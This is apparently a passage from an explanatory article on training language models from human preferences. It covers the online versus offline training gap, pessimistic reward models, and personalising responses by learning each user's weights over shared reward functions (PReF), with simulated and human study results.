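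The cause of the gap between online and offline training is less clear. Tang and colleagues found that neither more varied nor better responses in the dataset convincingly explained it, and larger models didn't remove it. Models trained offline became better at telling which of two responses was preferable but worse at writing responses. Offline training improved when the dataset contained responses similar to those of the starting model.

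According to a summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), *The Importance of Online Data* shows that offline methods need data that cover the whole space of possible responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. Offline training can go wrong because the loss depends on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Both can become less likely, as long as the worse one falls further, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has judged. Sampling from the current model can reveal these responses so that the KL penalty can be applied to them. The method in *The Importance of Online Data* does this while still learning preferences from the old comparisons, so it needs no further human answers.

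A model doesn't always learn best from its own fresh responses. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained version of Mistral-7B seems to have gained more from a larger model's much better responses than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more training, did better with their own. Developers who lack the resources to generate new responses can also train the reward model to give lower scores where it might be wrong. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that this worked about as well as or better than several established methods on two tasks with fairly small models, even without a KL penalty.

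The experiments therefore give good reasons to train on the current model's responses, but much weaker evidence on how often to ask people for their preferences. They also concern how well the reward model reflects the annotators. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a single reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons gives short answers a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. More comparisons make this estimate more precise, but users who want long answers still get a model that favours short ones.

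### A few questions for each user

A developer can keep the differences between people by recording who gave each answer. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that each user's reward is a mixture of a few shared base functions:

r_u(x, y) = λ_u·φ(x, y)

The vector φ(x, y) contains the base functions' scores for a response, and λ_u contains user u's weights. These weights can be negative, since a user may dislike long or formal answers. Nobody has to define the base functions in advance.

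The system learns the base functions, φ, from a table with one row for each annotator and one column for each pair of responses. Each entry records which response the annotator preferred. The system uses singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in the table, takes these as a first guess, and then adjusts φ and all the annotators' weights to better fit the recorded preferences. If people who like short responses tend to like them for every prompt, a single base function can capture that preference.

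When a new user arrives, φ stays fixed and the system only estimates the user's weights. It shows the user two responses to compare, choosing the pair for which its current estimate could be most wrong. After several comparisons about length, for example, its estimate of that weight might be accurate, so it would choose a pair that tests formality instead. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

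The language model needs no retraining for the new user. In one version, it generates several responses and the system picks the one with the highest λ_u·φ(x, y). This takes extra computation for every response, but the company doesn't have to train millions of models.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested the method, PReF, with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had two preferences, such as liking short and informal answers. The table shows how often personalised responses beat the original model's responses, compared with two earlier ways of representing users:

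| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, a mixture of base functions | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL, a network that infers a hidden description of the user | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL, distance from the user's ideal point | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Ten answers were enough for most of the benefit. On another dataset, the researchers tested instructions that participants had written to describe how they wanted a model to behave. These instructions produced better responses than the default 62% of the time, compared with 77% for PReF after five answers and 80% after ten. Language models again judged the responses, so this doesn't prove that people are bad at describing what they want.

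In a smaller study with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned only from the first 15 pairs, though the volunteers did not know this. In the other 15, they chose between a default response from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and a personalised version of it. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base functions came entirely from simulated users, so it is encouraging that they worked at all for real people.

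The study doesn't show how much of this gain came from personalisation. If nearly everyone preferred answers slightly longer than GPT-4o's default, making them longer for all users would have won most comparisons too. Showing volunteers some responses tailored to another participant would have tested this.

Fifteen answers also leave a user's weights quite uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring this uncertainty and for estimating each user separately. If most people who like short responses also like informal ones, a user's answer about length is also weak evidence about tone. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) also uses other people's answers, in a simplified model. The system starts with an estimate from old comparisons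 by imperfect raters and revises it as a user scores its responses. The annotators' answers can then reduce the number of questions the user is asked, and the user's own answers can still override them.
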